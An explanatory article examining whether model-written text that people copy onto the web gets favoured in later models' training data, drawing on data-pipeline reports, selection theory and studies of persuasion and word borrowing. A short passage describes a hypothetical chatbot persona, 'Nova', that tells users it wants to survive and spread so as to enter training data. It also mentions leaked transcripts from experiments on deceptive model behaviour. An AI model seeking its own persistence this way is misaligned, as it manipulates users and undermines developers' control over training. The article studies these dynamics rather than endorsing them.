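# Whether training on model-written text favours the outputs that people copy most

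## What does it mean for training data to favour some model outputs?

A large language model is a computer program trained to predict text using a very large collection of it, called the training corpus. Most of that text comes from the public web. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, people have also been posting model-written text on the web, and developers collect some of it to train later models. This loop is called corpus feedback.

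People copy only some of what a chatbot writes, such as a reply that made them laugh or a definition they could not have put better themselves. The replies they pick may share a trait, such as a favoured word, a tone or a character. If so, the trait may be more common in the training corpus than it was in the chatbot's output. A successor, meaning any later model whose training data includes the copied text, might then show the trait more strongly. Whether this counts as natural selection among models depends largely on engineering details.

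### How developers build a model

The Allen Institute for AI is one of the few developers that publish their data recipes in full, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage for the model family of that name. The team started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, running up to the end of 2024. They used simple rules to remove spam, very short and very long pages, pages full of repetition and anything not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Deduplication, the removal of repeated or nearly repeated text, left 9.7 billion. A small classifier then scored each page for quality, and the team used the scores to decide which pages to drop and which to repeat.

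Pretraining, the longest stage, adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it better predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in this material. Olmo 3 was pretrained on roughly six trillion tokens, about three quarters of them from web pages. It then went through a shorter stage called midtraining, on 100 billion tokens chosen to improve mathematics, code and question answering. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. According to Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, a pretrained model can already simulate what a helpful "Assistant" character would say, and post-training promotes that character's knowledgeable, helpful responses and suppresses the ineffective or harmful ones.

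An older model's text can enter training data at several of these points. The most obvious is the web crawl, which is the only one that depends on people copying the text. Developers also add model-written text on purpose, and this can pass on a trait even if nobody outside the company ever saw the text. More than half of Olmo's midtraining tokens come from sources its team labels synthetic, including reasoning traces from Google's Gemini and other companies' models. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), which describes a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, lists large-scale synthetic data as one of four main sources. Anthropic also mentions synthetic data from other models in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

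Older models also affect which human-written pages get into the training data. The Olmo quality classifier was trained to recognise good text partly using UltraChat and WildChat, two collections of chatbot conversations. The JoyAI developers fine-tuned models from Alibaba's Qwen series to score web documents.

### The path of one sentence

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how to apologise to her neighbour, and the reply includes the line "An apology that explains itself is halfway to an excuse." Many things have to happen before that line reaches a successor model's training data through the web.

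The user usually has to make the reply public herself, and most people close the chat without posting anything. If she posts a screenshot, the text is part of an image, and a pipeline that extracts text from web pages will miss it. Replies can also become web pages without anyone quoting them. VICE's *Whoops. Grok Just Leaked 370,000 User Chats to Google* relays a Forbes report that more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot, had turned up in search results.

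Suppose someone types out a chatbot's text on a forum and a blogger reuses it. The blogger may paraphrase it, which keeps the idea but loses the wording. He may also leave out that a chatbot wrote it, so later readers can't tell.

Next, a crawler has to fetch the blog. Anthropic (2026) states in its public training-data summary for Claude Opus 5 that its crawler obeys robots.txt, the file in which a site's owner tells crawlers what not to fetch, and does not get around paywalls, passwords or CAPTCHAs. The collection period ran from March 2024 to July 2026, so a post from August 2026 could only be collected for a later model.

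Filtering and deduplication come after that, and how a text is copied matters as much here as how often. Exact deduplication alone removed 67% of the pages in the Olmo pool. If fifty sites republish the whole blog post, one copy remains, but fifty quotations of the line in different articles can all stay, because the Olmo rule for repeated passages applies only to passages of 500 bytes or more and the line has 56. A low quality score could still remove any of those articles, though quality filtering may become weaker. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that training on an unfiltered crawl led to a lower prediction error than training on filtered versions of it, once the model was large enough and trained for long enough. That model had just a billion parameters, so the result is only a hint about frontier practice.

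A document that passes the filters may still not be used in training. The Olmo web pool held 9.67 billion documents, and the final mix used 3.15 billion of them, some more than once. How often a text appears in training, and with what sampling weight, determines its corpus weight, meaning its influence on the trained model. One line among trillions of tokens may have no detectable effect, and post-training can remove an effect that pretraining had.

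In at least one documented case, transcripts that a developer published entered a model's training data and affected its outputs. Anthropic found in testing that an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes referred to "Jones Foods", a fictional poultry company from Anthropic's published experiments on deceptive behaviour in models. The Claude Opus 4 system card traces this to about 150,000 transcripts from those experiments, which had gone online and then into the pretraining data without the instructions that explained the fiction. Anthropic attributed the effect to the size of the set and its distinctive format. Training on an earlier model's answers to the same prompts largely removed the behaviour. Anthropic now adds machine-readable markers to the transcripts it releases so that developers can exclude them from training data.

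The diagnosis is Anthropic's inference, and no published comparison run omits the transcripts, but the odd details make it hard to doubt. The case shows that model-written text can influence a later model through its training data. It isn't evidence that quotable text has more influence, because researchers released these transcripts in bulk and people hadn't shared them because they liked them.

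### Three claims that are easy to run together

The suspicion that training favours certain outputs combines three claims. The copying claim is that people repost and imitate some model text more than other model text. The inheritance claim is that the traits of the much-copied text become more common in later models as a result. The lineage claim is that this gives one model line, meaning a single developer's successive models, an advantage over other lines, which it passes on to its later versions.

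Later models don't always inherit the outputs that people copy. The apology line might be the most popular sentence of the year and still have no effect on them, because people shared it as an image, or because they reposted one whole page and deduplication removed all but one copy. A developer can also notice a trait and train it out of the model.

A model's traits can be inherited through its text without any gain for the line that produced it. In late 2023, Grok refused a user's request and cited OpenAI's use case policy. The Hindu reported that Igor Babushkin, an xAI engineer, explained that the web was full of ChatGPT's outputs and that xAI had accidentally picked some up in a large crawl. A trait of OpenAI's models had passed to a successor built by a competitor, and it is hard to see how OpenAI benefited. Such transfers should be expected by default, since any developer with a crawler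 can collect text from the public web. For the lineage claim to hold, the trait would have to return mostly to the line it came from, or help that line in some other way that its rivals do not share. Even that would not be enough to meet the formal conditions for Darwinian evolution.

A developer can also make a trait more common in later models by training them on synthetic text that has the trait, without any public copying. Finding an old model's habits in a new one therefore does not establish that people spread them.

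### Copying advantage and sheer volume

A trait's copying advantage is how many more copies or imitations a text with that trait gets than an otherwise similar text without it. It is different from how much text a model puts on the web.

Two imaginary chatbots write ten million and one million replies a day, and the users of both post one reply in a thousand. The web gains 10,000 posts a day from the large chatbot and 1,000 from the small one, so the large chatbot's habits will be ten times as common in the next crawl even though its sentences are no more quotable. If the small chatbot were twice as quotable, its users would post one reply in five hundred, but it would still contribute only 2,000 posts against 10,000. Counting pages alone would then wrongly identify the large chatbot as the favoured one, even though the small one's replies are more likely to be copied.

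Measuring whether training data favours some model outputs requires knowing how many replies people could have posted but did not. A web crawl contains only the posted replies. Developers have the full logs, so the question is harder for outsiders to study.

Comparing replies from the same model is cleaner, because the number of users is then the same for both kinds of reply. If 5% of a chatbot's replies contain a certain flourish and 8% of the posted replies do, people posted replies with the flourish about 1.65 times as often as replies without it. That figure could still mislead, because the flourish may appear mostly in answers to interesting questions, and people may be posting those answers because of the questions.

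### The evolutionary vocabulary

The practice of describing this in evolutionary terms comes from the study of cultural evolution, which treats the spread of skills, words and beliefs as a process of variation, transmission and selection. In *Machine Culture* (2023), Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues argued that intelligent machines were changing all three. Their example of variation is AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with moves that people were unlikely to make. Human professionals played better afterwards. For transmission, they cite chatbots, from which people now learn things they would once have learned from other people. For selection, they cite recommender systems, which pick what people see and whom they follow.

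Brinkmann and colleagues add that humans select machines in turn, when annotators rate a model's answers during training, when people assemble training data, and when customers choose one product over another. Customer choice makes selection harder to distinguish from volume, because a trait that attracts customers will increase a model's output without making any single reply more quotable. They thought it inevitable that future machines would train on a mixture of human and machine content, as part of a feedback cycle between making content and selecting it. In a table of tentative conjectures, they suggest that selection of machine-generated content could become a main driver of cultural evolution. The paper presents a framework and a research agenda, and does not measure this cycle.

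Raymond Douglas's *Selection Pressures on LM Personas* later applied the idea to personas, the characters that a model presents in conversation. It compares "Nova", a character that tells users it wants to survive and spread the word, with an imagined "Stella" that asks them to delete the conversation. People write about Nova, so Nova gets into the training data. The argument is simple and rests on anecdotes.

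Drift and selection can look alike. Drift is change in a trait's frequency through chance in sampling, with no trait favoured. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, analyses drift in very simple models that predict each word from the few words before it. If a word makes up one millionth of a corpus and a model writes half a million words, the word will more likely than not be missing from them by chance, and a model that learns only from that batch cannot bring it back. As an illustration, Riis fitted such a model to Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction and retrained it on its own output for ten generations. Rare combinations of words disappeared and the prose became more generic. Riis does not claim that modern language models behave this way.

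Selection occurs when a trait becomes more or less common because the trait itself affects how much people copy or keep the text. If the same history ran many times, a different word would become common each time under drift, whereas under selection the same kind of text would keep becoming common. Change caused by sheer volume is closer to migration than to drift or selection, and is a separate process from both. In migration, newcomers change a population by arriving in large numbers, whatever their merits.

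The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines the remaining term, niche construction, as the process by which organisms modify their own environments and so alter the selection that acts on them. Earthworms are the standard example. They dry out easily, but their burrowing and mucus keep the soil moist enough for them to live in. Where such changes last, offspring inherit the altered environment along with their parents' genes. Biologists agree that organisms modify their environments but disagree, sometimes sharply, about how much this matters for evolution.

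Earlier models can affect which later text gets into a corpus, somewhat as earthworms change the soil they live in. For example, chatbot conversations helped set the standard for the Olmo quality classifier. The comparison is weaker on the question of who benefits. An earthworm's offspring live in the soil their parents worked, while any developer can crawl the ChatGPT text that users have posted online, or download a published classifier and use it to filter training data for a competing model.

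## How far can a small copying advantage carry a trait?

In theory, a trait that people copy slightly more than others can take over a training corpus completely or stay almost exactly at its starting frequency, depending mainly on how much of the corpus comes from outside the loop. The calculations below begin with a trait that has no advantage.

### Chance alone

Riis models a corpus in which a model's output replaces a share *a* of the text in each generation. Suppose a word makes up a fraction *m* of the corpus, and the new batch contains *M* tokens, each drawn independently at the current frequencies. If the word turns up *K* times in the batch, its new frequency is

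(1 − *a*)*m* + *aK*/*M*.

On average *K* equals *mM*, so the expected new frequency is still *m*. But *K* varies from batch to batch, which gives the new frequency a variance of *a*²*m*(1 − *m*)/*M*.

For a common trait in a large batch, that variance is tiny. If the trait has a 1% share and a million independent draws replace the whole corpus, its share will typically move by about 0.01 percentage points. If people copied the trait 1.2 times as often as other text, its share would rise by about 0.2 points, twenty times as much. But the tokens of one document are not independent, since a tone usually runs through the whole text. If the batch amounts to only a thousand independent documents, chance typically moves the share by 0.3 points and can easily hide the advantage. Web corpora contain billions of documents, so chance matters mainly for rare traits.

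Chance matters a great deal for rare traits, and a copying advantage only partly protects them. Suppose a new phrase occurs once, and each occurrence leaves 1.2 copies in the next batch on average, with the number varying at random. The phrase dies out about 69% of the time.

A word with no advantage can also take over the whole corpus by luck. Riis proves that a word filling *k* of the *M* positions does so with probability *k*/*M*, and that this probability does not depend on *a*. Replacing less text in each generation only slows the process. Riis tested this on the fiction of Conan Doyle and Jane Austen and on Charles Darwin's prose, using models whose context is only the previous two words. After twelve generations of full replacement, between 41% and 47% of the original vocabulary remained. With a quarter of the text replaced each time, at least 82% remained.

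Keeping old text can do more than delay the loss of words if it includes reference data, which developers put back unchanged in every generation. Reference data would let a lost word return, but the text that Riis keeps comes from the current corpus, which has already lost words. Takeover by luck is also extremely slow. In a corpus of a million tokens under full replacement, the natural time scale for this random drift is half a million generations.

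### What gets published, and what later models learn

Riis then adds selection through a publication rule that determines which text enters the public record. The simulated writers can look a few tokens ahead before choosing the next one. Under what Riis calls descriptive publication, they publish whatever they generate. In the long run, the corpus contains only patterns that a model with a short memory can reproduce, and looking ahead no longer makes a difference. Riis calls such a corpus shallow.

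Normative publication favours text that meets a standard such as correctness, quality or novelty. If the standard requires patterns longer than the model's short memory can hold, those patterns persist. Riis measures how far the corpus differs from what the short-memory model would write, and this difference stays above zero. It is at most *L* log₂ *s* bits, where *L* is the number of tokens the writers look ahead and *s* is the vocabulary size.

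Selection is easiest to picture in code, because a test suite can reject a program whose last line contradicts its first. Ordinary prose has no such test. Riis suggests that selection of prose may only reinforce patterns that social or editorial tastes already favour, and quotability would be one of them.

Riis proves that a model trained to predict the next token will learn the token frequencies of the published text, or the closest approximation its architecture allows. It learns nothing about unpublished drafts. So if a trait is more common in the text people publish than in the text models generate, later models learn the higher, published frequency.

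How the successor generates text also matters. If it samples in proportion to the probabilities it has learned, a phrase that opens 60% of public texts will open 60% of its outputs. If it always picks the most likely token, that phrase can open every output, and a phrase at 40% disappears. A software setting can therefore turn a small lead into total dominance in one generation, without any further copying by people.

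### When people pick the training data

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, include a measure of how much people like a given output, which Riis does not. Their model is the closest thing here to a theory of copying advantage. They had image generators in mind. Midjourney gave users four images for each request and let them choose one to enlarge, and the public dataset JourneyDB collected the enlarged images.

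In their model, people see *K* outputs drawn at random from the current generator and pick one. Each output *x* has a reward *r*(*x*), a number for how much people like it. The probability of picking *x* is e^*r*(*x*) divided by the sum of the same quantity over all *K* outputs. The next generator trains on a mixture in which a share *c* consists of picked outputs and the rest is reference data. Its probability of producing *x* is then

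new *p*(*x*) = (1 − *c*) · ref(*x*) + *c* · *p*(*x*) · *H*(*x*),

where ref(*x*) is the frequency of *x* in the reference data and *H*(*x*) is the factor by which picking raises or lowers it. *H* is always below *K*, because an output can at best win every comparison in which it appears. When *K* is very large, *H*(*x*) becomes e^*r*(*x*) divided by the average of that quantity over everything the generator produces. Biologists use an equation of the same form for a population in which some types leave more offspring than others.

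The proofs assume that everyone has the same unchanging tastes and that the reward has an upper limit. The proofs about picked data also assume that each new generator reproduces its training mixture exactly, which no real generator does.

Without reference data (*c* = 1), the average of e^*r* rises in every generation by at least (K − 1)/K times its variance, divided by its maximum possible value. The rise is therefore fastest while outputs differ a lot in appeal, and it stops once they are all equally appealing. Eventually the generator produces only the outputs with the highest reward, in their original relative proportions. Given enough generations, an advantage of any size leads to this result. But picking only changes how common outputs are, so it cannot produce any that the first generator never did.

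Ferbach and colleagues prove that when the training data includes reference data, the average reward stays above its level in the reference data, so picking still has an effect. They also prove that the generator stays close to the reference data if *c* times *K* is below 1. They express closeness as a limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Under the same condition, the update rule also implies that no output's share can ever exceed (1 − *c*)/(1 − *cK*) times its share in the reference data. If people choose between two outputs and 75% of the training data is reference data, the limit is 1.5 times, however much they like the output. With four outputs to choose from, as on Midjourney, the guarantee applies only if more than 75% of the data is reference data.

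Repeated picking can have the same effect as reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of post-training. Developers use this method to train a model towards outputs that people rate highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Ferbach and colleagues show that, for very large *K* and no reference data, *t* generations of picking lead to the same distribution as one ideal run of this training with the penalty's weight set to 1/*t*. In this idealised setting, people who share only the outputs they like would unknowingly influence the model in the same way as annotators who rate its outputs.

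The team tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and ships. In each round their generator produced 50,000 images, a simulated user kept 2,500, and the generator trained on those. When the user preferred airplanes, the generator produced almost only airplanes after ten rounds.

In a second experiment, the user preferred the images that a classifier was most confident about, regardless of class. The classes still became increasingly unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some than about others. When real images made up two thirds of the training data, the classes stayed roughly equal while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

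The second experiment is more relevant to text because a trait that nobody chose can spread alongside one that people chose. If people mostly shared a chatbot's most confident answers, the topics it writes about confidently could also become more common.

### A trait that starts at 1%

Suppose a trait appears in 1% of a model's outputs and in 1% of the reference data, and people copy outputs with the trait 1.2 times as often as outputs without it. Copying then multiplies the odds of the trait (the share with it divided by the share without it) by 1.2 in each generation.

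If all training text comes from the loop, nothing offsets the copying advantage. The trait's odds start at 1 to 99 and grow by a factor of 1.2 each generation. After ten generations they are about 6.2 times higher, which gives the trait a share of about 5.9%. It would reach half of all text after about 25 generations.

Now suppose that 75% of the training text is fixed reference data. After one generation, the trait makes up almost 1.2% of the copied quarter but still 1% of the rest, so its share of the whole is 1.05%. The next generation of copying starts from 1.05%, and the fixed data again keeps the share close to 1%. The share settles near 1.07% and is almost there by the third generation. Even if people copied the trait twice as often as other text, its final share would be only about 1.5%.

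The results for other amounts of reference data are quite uneven:

| Fixed reference data | Trait's share after ten generations | Trait's share in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9% | 100% |
| 10% | 3.5% | 41% |
| 20% | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| 50% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 75% | 1.07% | 1.07% |

The jump between 20% and 10% occurs because a rare trait can keep growing only if its copying advantage, multiplied by the loop's share of the training data, is more than 1. For an advantage of 1.2, the loop has to supply more than five sixths of the text. If it supplies only a quarter, people would have to copy text with the trait more than four times as often as other text.

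The reference data also keeps the trait from disappearing in this example. If the fixed 75% did not contain the trait, the trait's share would fall by about 70% each generation, even though people still preferred it.

These results would change if human writing changed too, since people pick up expressions from what they read. Suppose human writers took up the trait as fast as models did, so that it was always as common in their 75% of the corpus as in the models' latest output. Their text would no longer pull the trait back to 1%. Each generation would multiply the trait's share by about 0.75 + 0.25 × 1.2, or 1.05. The share would reach only about 1.6% after ten generations, but it would keep growing and pass half of all text after nearly a hundred.

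When people pick up the trait by imitating models, their own writing is no longer strictly reference data. What happens to the trait in the long run may therefore depend more on whether human writers imitate models than on the exact share of the web that models write.

### Hostile copying and changing tastes

The figure of 1.2 is an average over everyone who copies, and some of them may want something different from the rest. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) considers a company that pays people to use a rival's image generator and pick the images that ordinary users dislike. The rival then trains its next generator on a mixture of these picks and those of ordinary users.

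They show that two terms determine how much the next generator pleases ordinary users. The first is never negative and depends on how widely outputs differ in their appeal to those users. The second depends on the covariance between ordinary and hostile preferences. The generator still moves towards what ordinary users like if the two sets of preferences mostly agree, but it may move away if they conflict.

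In the 1% example without reference data, the trait would lose its advantage and stay at its current level if as little as one sixth of all copying came from people who never copied text with the trait.

Wei and Zhang tested this on CIFAR-10 with simulated users who liked airplanes best and ranked the other classes in a fixed order. In the attack, an algorithm chose up to 20% of the recorded preferences and reversed them. The generator ended up producing mostly the classes that users liked least. Reversing preferences at random did less damage, and the results varied a lot between runs.

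Mixing in real images brought the classes closer to their proportions in the real data but did not restore the users' favourites. This is expected because reference data dilutes honest and hostile preferences alike. It can prevent one class from taking over, but the generator can't learn from it what people wanted.

Preferences may also change because of what people see. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) add this effect to the Ferbach model in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*. They represent users' tastes as a list of weights on features of the output, such as its tone or topic. After each generation, the weights move a small step towards the average features of the new model's output, so users come to like what they see more of.

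Without reference data, almost any output can then win out. As long as no other output has exactly the same features, each output has a stable end state in which the model produces only that output and users like its features best. The winner can therefore depend on the starting point, whereas under fixed tastes the output with the highest reward always wins.

The proof of this "winner lock-in" covers only outputs that start with more than three quarters of the total and closely match users' tastes, so it does not show that a rare trait can take over.

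The experiments started from a lower level, with each CIFAR-10 class making up about 10% of the images. When users initially preferred airplanes, airplanes passed 95% by round twenty, and when they initially preferred cats, cats took over in the same way. No class started ahead in numbers, so the initial lead was in users' tastes.

These preferences were also very strong, with a typical airplane image at the start more than a hundred times as likely to be picked as a typical image from another class. When Wei and colleagues weakened the preference to a ratio of about 2.7, the classes stayed close to balanced for all twenty rounds. According to the update rule, even that preference should have given airplanes over 90% of the total within about six rounds. Short training runs may explain the difference, but the paper does not test this. Whatever the cause, the result suggests that an advantage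 of 1.2 might not show up at all in an experiment of this kind.

Airplanes did not take over sooner when users' tastes changed faster. The generator began with an even mixture of classes, so users who adapted quickly first became more indifferent between them. Their tastes shifted back towards airplanes, strengthening the airplanes' lead, only after airplanes had become more common.

Changing tastes make it harder to tell selection from drift. If the same history ran many times, early chance events could put a different trait in the lead each time, and people would then come to prefer that trait and copy it more. The trait would be spreading by selection, even though it first took the lead by chance.

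Enough reference data removes this dependence on the starting point. Wei and colleagues prove that if the share of picked data is below a certain threshold, every starting point leads to the same end state. With preferences as strong as those in the main experiments, picked data would have to make up less than one ten-billionth of the training mixture. They acknowledge that this threshold rests on worst-case estimates.

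In practice, much less reference data was enough. With 90% reference data, the class proportions stayed close to even whether users started out preferring airplanes or cats. With 50%, airplanes levelled off at around half of all images. The mix of classes in the reference data also mattered. When an even mix supplied half of the training data, frogs made up 6.7% of the images, below the team's target of 8%. A mix that favoured frogs and three other classes kept frogs at 8.4%, although it supplied only a third of the data.

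### What the theory leaves out

Wei and colleagues also ran their experiment on text, using GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and news stories on four topics. When users initially preferred sports and there was no reference data, sports made up over 90% of the output by round ten, which was the predicted direction. But GPT-2 did not reproduce its training data very accurately. Even when it trained only on an equal mixture of the four topics, it produced them in unequal amounts, and world news reached only about 37.5% of the level that the theory predicted. The proportions also fluctuated between rounds. Learning errors of this size could easily cancel or exaggerate a 20% copying advantage.

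These models also leave out post-training, apart from the comparison that Ferbach and colleagues draw with human feedback. The 1% example assumes that the trait is as common in the next model's output as in its training data, but a real developer changes the model considerably in between. If post-training cut the odds of the trait to a tenth, it would undo more than twelve generations of copying with an advantage of 1.2. It could just as well make the trait more common, and an outsider might then mistake the developer's choice for the effect of copying.

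The theory also applies the same rule in every generation, but developers change the architecture, data recipe and filters between models. Riis notes that what a model learns from the same public text depends on its architecture. A trait could lose its advantage if the next model expresses it in a less quotable way.

Most of these results describe a single model that retrains on its own output, but developers on the web collect text from one another's models. Wei and colleagues summarise related work on several models that train on each other's output, where the effect of people's picks on any one model could strengthen, weaken or reverse.

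Finally, there have been very few generations. If text takes about a year to be published, crawled and used in a released model, chatbot text has been through at most four generations since late 2022. Even with no reference data, a copying advantage of 1.2 would take a trait from 1% to only 2.1% in four generations. Developers also reuse old web pages. Many of the crawls behind Olmo 3 were made before ChatGPT's release, so a good deal of its training text contains no ChatGPT output.

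## Which features make people copy or imitate model text?

The calculations above assumed a copying advantage of 1.2. Whether any real trait of model text has such an advantage depends on what readers do after reading it. They may quote a reply, change their minds because of it or pick up its vocabulary, and only some of these responses add text to the web.

### Memorable and shared text

Film dialogue is a good place to test whether phrasing alone makes a line memorable, because the same character speaks both famous and forgotten lines. In *You had me at hello*, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Cheng and colleagues (2012) compared more and less memorable film quotes, controlling for the speaker and the setting. On average, the memorable lines used less common words but arranged them in common sentence patterns. They were also more general, so people could easily apply them to new situations. The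 invented line about apologies in the first section is general and has plain grammar, but its words are not unusual.

Emotion affects sharing too. In *What Makes Online Content Viral?* (2012), Jonah Berger and Katherine Milkman studied which of almost 7,000 New York Times articles, published over three months, reached the newspaper's most-emailed list. Articles that inspired awe, anger or anxiety did so more often and sad articles less often, even after Berger and Milkman accounted for how prominently the newspaper had displayed them. However, emailing an article to a friend does not add any text to the public web.

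Copying posts on Facebook is closer to the kind of copying that matters for training data. In *Information Evolution in Social Networks*, Lada Adamic and colleagues (2014) followed thousands of pieces of text that users had copied hundreds of millions of times in total. Users often altered the text, and the changes accumulated over successive copies. Some phrases, including requests to repost, helped posts spread and appeared in many otherwise unrelated posts. The finding about requests is relevant to chatbot personas that ask users to write about them.

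People wrote all the text in these studies. Typical model text seems to have the common sentence patterns of a memorable film line but lack its unusual words. In *Language models and language change*, Trott found that the words in a sample of model-written passages were easier to predict than those in human-written passages. Trott also describes a 2024 study in which models summarising films reused the same grammatical templates far more than human writers did.

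A chatbot that writes millions of replies a day could be dull on average and still produce many striking lines. People post the replies that stand out and ignore the average ones, so a measure of a model's typical style may be a poor guide to what its users copy.

### Persuasion

A reply can strongly affect a reader who never repeats any of it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) describe four experiments in which 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations with an AI system, a human persuader or a neutral chatbot. In the experiments on attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it. The neutral chatbot instead talked about something non-political, and the team used those conversations as the baseline for every effect.

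| Human persuaders | Their effect on agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the topics themselves and spent about eight paid hours preparing. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for a conversation with a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity.

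None of these outcomes measures copying, and the source of the AI systems' advantage makes copying less likely. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held an AI system to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it lost its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching. Across conditions, the number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how much people changed their minds. An unrestricted AI system made about 37 such claims per conversation, spread over roughly 1,900 words, so someone who quotes one sentence passes on very little of what made the conversation persuasive.

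A persuaded reader might still repeat the arguments in her own words, which could bring a model's claims into the training corpus, but not its style. This would not favour true claims, because accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. The reader would probably also have to write soon after being persuaded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

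Persuasiveness could also increase the amount of a model's text on the web, for example if political campaigns pick the most persuasive model to post in public forums. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the number of people who see a message usually varies far more than its persuasiveness does, so reach may matter more.

The coaching gives some evidence that people imitate model text. Forty-three debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them chat with the AI system that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. Afterwards, their messages were 19% longer and they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. They had taken on a trait of the model's text, although their persuasiveness did not clearly improve. The study compared the same people before and after coaching, and they had more practice the second time, so the coaching may not explain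 the whole change. They were also competing for cash bonuses, unlike most people who read a chatbot's reply.

### Model words in scientific writing

The largest studies of imitation count single words. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez et al., 2025) adapted a method from research on excess deaths during the pandemic. It calculated the share of abstracts containing a given word in each year from 2010 to 2024, using 15.1 million biomedical abstracts. It then used the trend across 2021 and 2022 to project the share for 2024, and compared that with the actual share. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected.

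Vocabulary also changed quickly during the pandemic, but the words that rose sharply in use then were nearly all about its subject matter, such as "respiratory" and "remdesivir". The words that rose in 2024 were nearly all style words, two thirds of them verbs. Kobak and colleagues found 379 of these style words. The share of abstracts containing any of a group of rare style words was about 13.5 percentage points higher than expected, and a group of common ones showed about the same increase. At least that share of the year's abstracts had therefore probably passed through a language model. The true share could be much higher, because a model can edit an abstract without adding any of these words.

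Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, turned this lower bound into an estimate. Suppose that a share β of papers had help from a model. If *h* is the share of unassisted papers that contain a marker word and *g* is the share of assisted papers that do, then the share of all papers with the word is

*q* = (1 − β)*h* + β*g*.

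Nobody can observe *g* directly, but it cannot exceed 1, so β must be at least (*q* − *h*)/(1 − *h*). In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, compared with the 33% predicted from the trend before ChatGPT. At least 0.17/0.67, or 25%, of abstracts must have had help from a model. With longer lists of marker words, nearly every assisted paper contains at least one of them, so *g* is close to 1 and the bound is close to the true value of β. In simulations, the method was off by less than two percentage points.

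It gave an estimate of 89% for December 2025 when applied to about 1.2 million open-access papers. Authors seem to use models more for argument than for procedure, since the estimate for passages of equal length was 68% in discussion sections and 32% in methods sections.

Both studies treat a rise in marker words as a sign that authors used a model, but they cannot distinguish those authors from ones who read a lot of model text and began to write "delve" themselves. If the second group is large, *h* is higher than the old trend predicts and the estimate of model use is too high. For example, if unassisted authors now used "these" in 36% of abstracts instead of 33%, the lower bound from that word would fall from 25% to 22%. If they had begun to avoid it and used it in only 30%, the bound would rise to 29%.

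Kobak and colleagues expected borrowing to be much smaller and slower than direct use, and Holzwarth and colleagues agree. They note that their estimates broadly match surveys, including one by the publisher Wiley in which over 70% of respondents in mid-2025 said they used models for help with writing. This makes direct use the more likely explanation for most of the rise, though borrowing may explain some of it.

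Words that a model uses unusually often reach published papers, and from there possibly a training corpus, both when authors paste in model text and when they adopt the words themselves. Pasted words should disappear from new papers soon after the model stops producing them, but words that have become part of a person's own vocabulary can stay in use.

Authors also decide which of a model's suggestions to keep. Estimated model use in 2025 was 85% for papers from South Korea and 28% for papers from the United Kingdom. Editing may explain part of that gap. Kobak and colleagues suggest that native speakers could be using models just as often but deleting more of the unnatural words. If so, authors who are better at spotting "delve" delete it more often, which selects against the word before publication.

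*Human–LLM Collaboration Is Transforming Complexity Metrics in Scientific Texts* (Bentley, Vidiella and colleagues, 2026) compares word turnover in abstracts from the preprint server arXiv with what random copying would produce. It counts how many new words entered the list of the *y* most common content words each year. If writers copy words in proportion to their current frequency, that number should grow roughly as *y* to the power 0.86. A higher exponent suggests that writers favour words that are already popular. The exponent fell from 1.15 for the years up to 2022 to 0.97 for 2023 and 2024, and turnover rose sharply.

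The later pattern is closer to random copying, but it is based on only two yearly changes. A surge of papers about language models could also have added new words to the list. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that such totals cannot show what individual writers were doing.

### Model words in speech

Spontaneous speech is a better test than writing of whether people have changed their own usage, because nobody can paste a chatbot's sentence into an unplanned conversation. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, examined more than 30,000 papers and 1,000 presentations from machine-learning conferences and found that words such as "significant" had become more common in both. Conference talks are only a partial test, because speakers often prepare a script, and some may have used a chatbot to help write it.

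For *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) collected 22.1 million words from 17 conversational podcasts on science and technology, with equal numbers of episodes from before and after 2022. Of 34 words that chatbots are known to overuse, 20 occurred in the transcripts. These 20 words became about 23% more common on average, while 87 of their synonyms rose by only about 3%, which could easily be chance.

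The results for single words were less consistent. "Surpass" more than doubled, but "realm" and "crucial", both well-known chatbot words, became less common. "Align" rose, perhaps because guests were talking about AI alignment. "Delve" rose by 47%, but it occurred only a few dozen times in each period, so the increase could be chance. Anderson and colleagues don't settle on a cause. Many of these words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, and people might have kept adopting them anyway.

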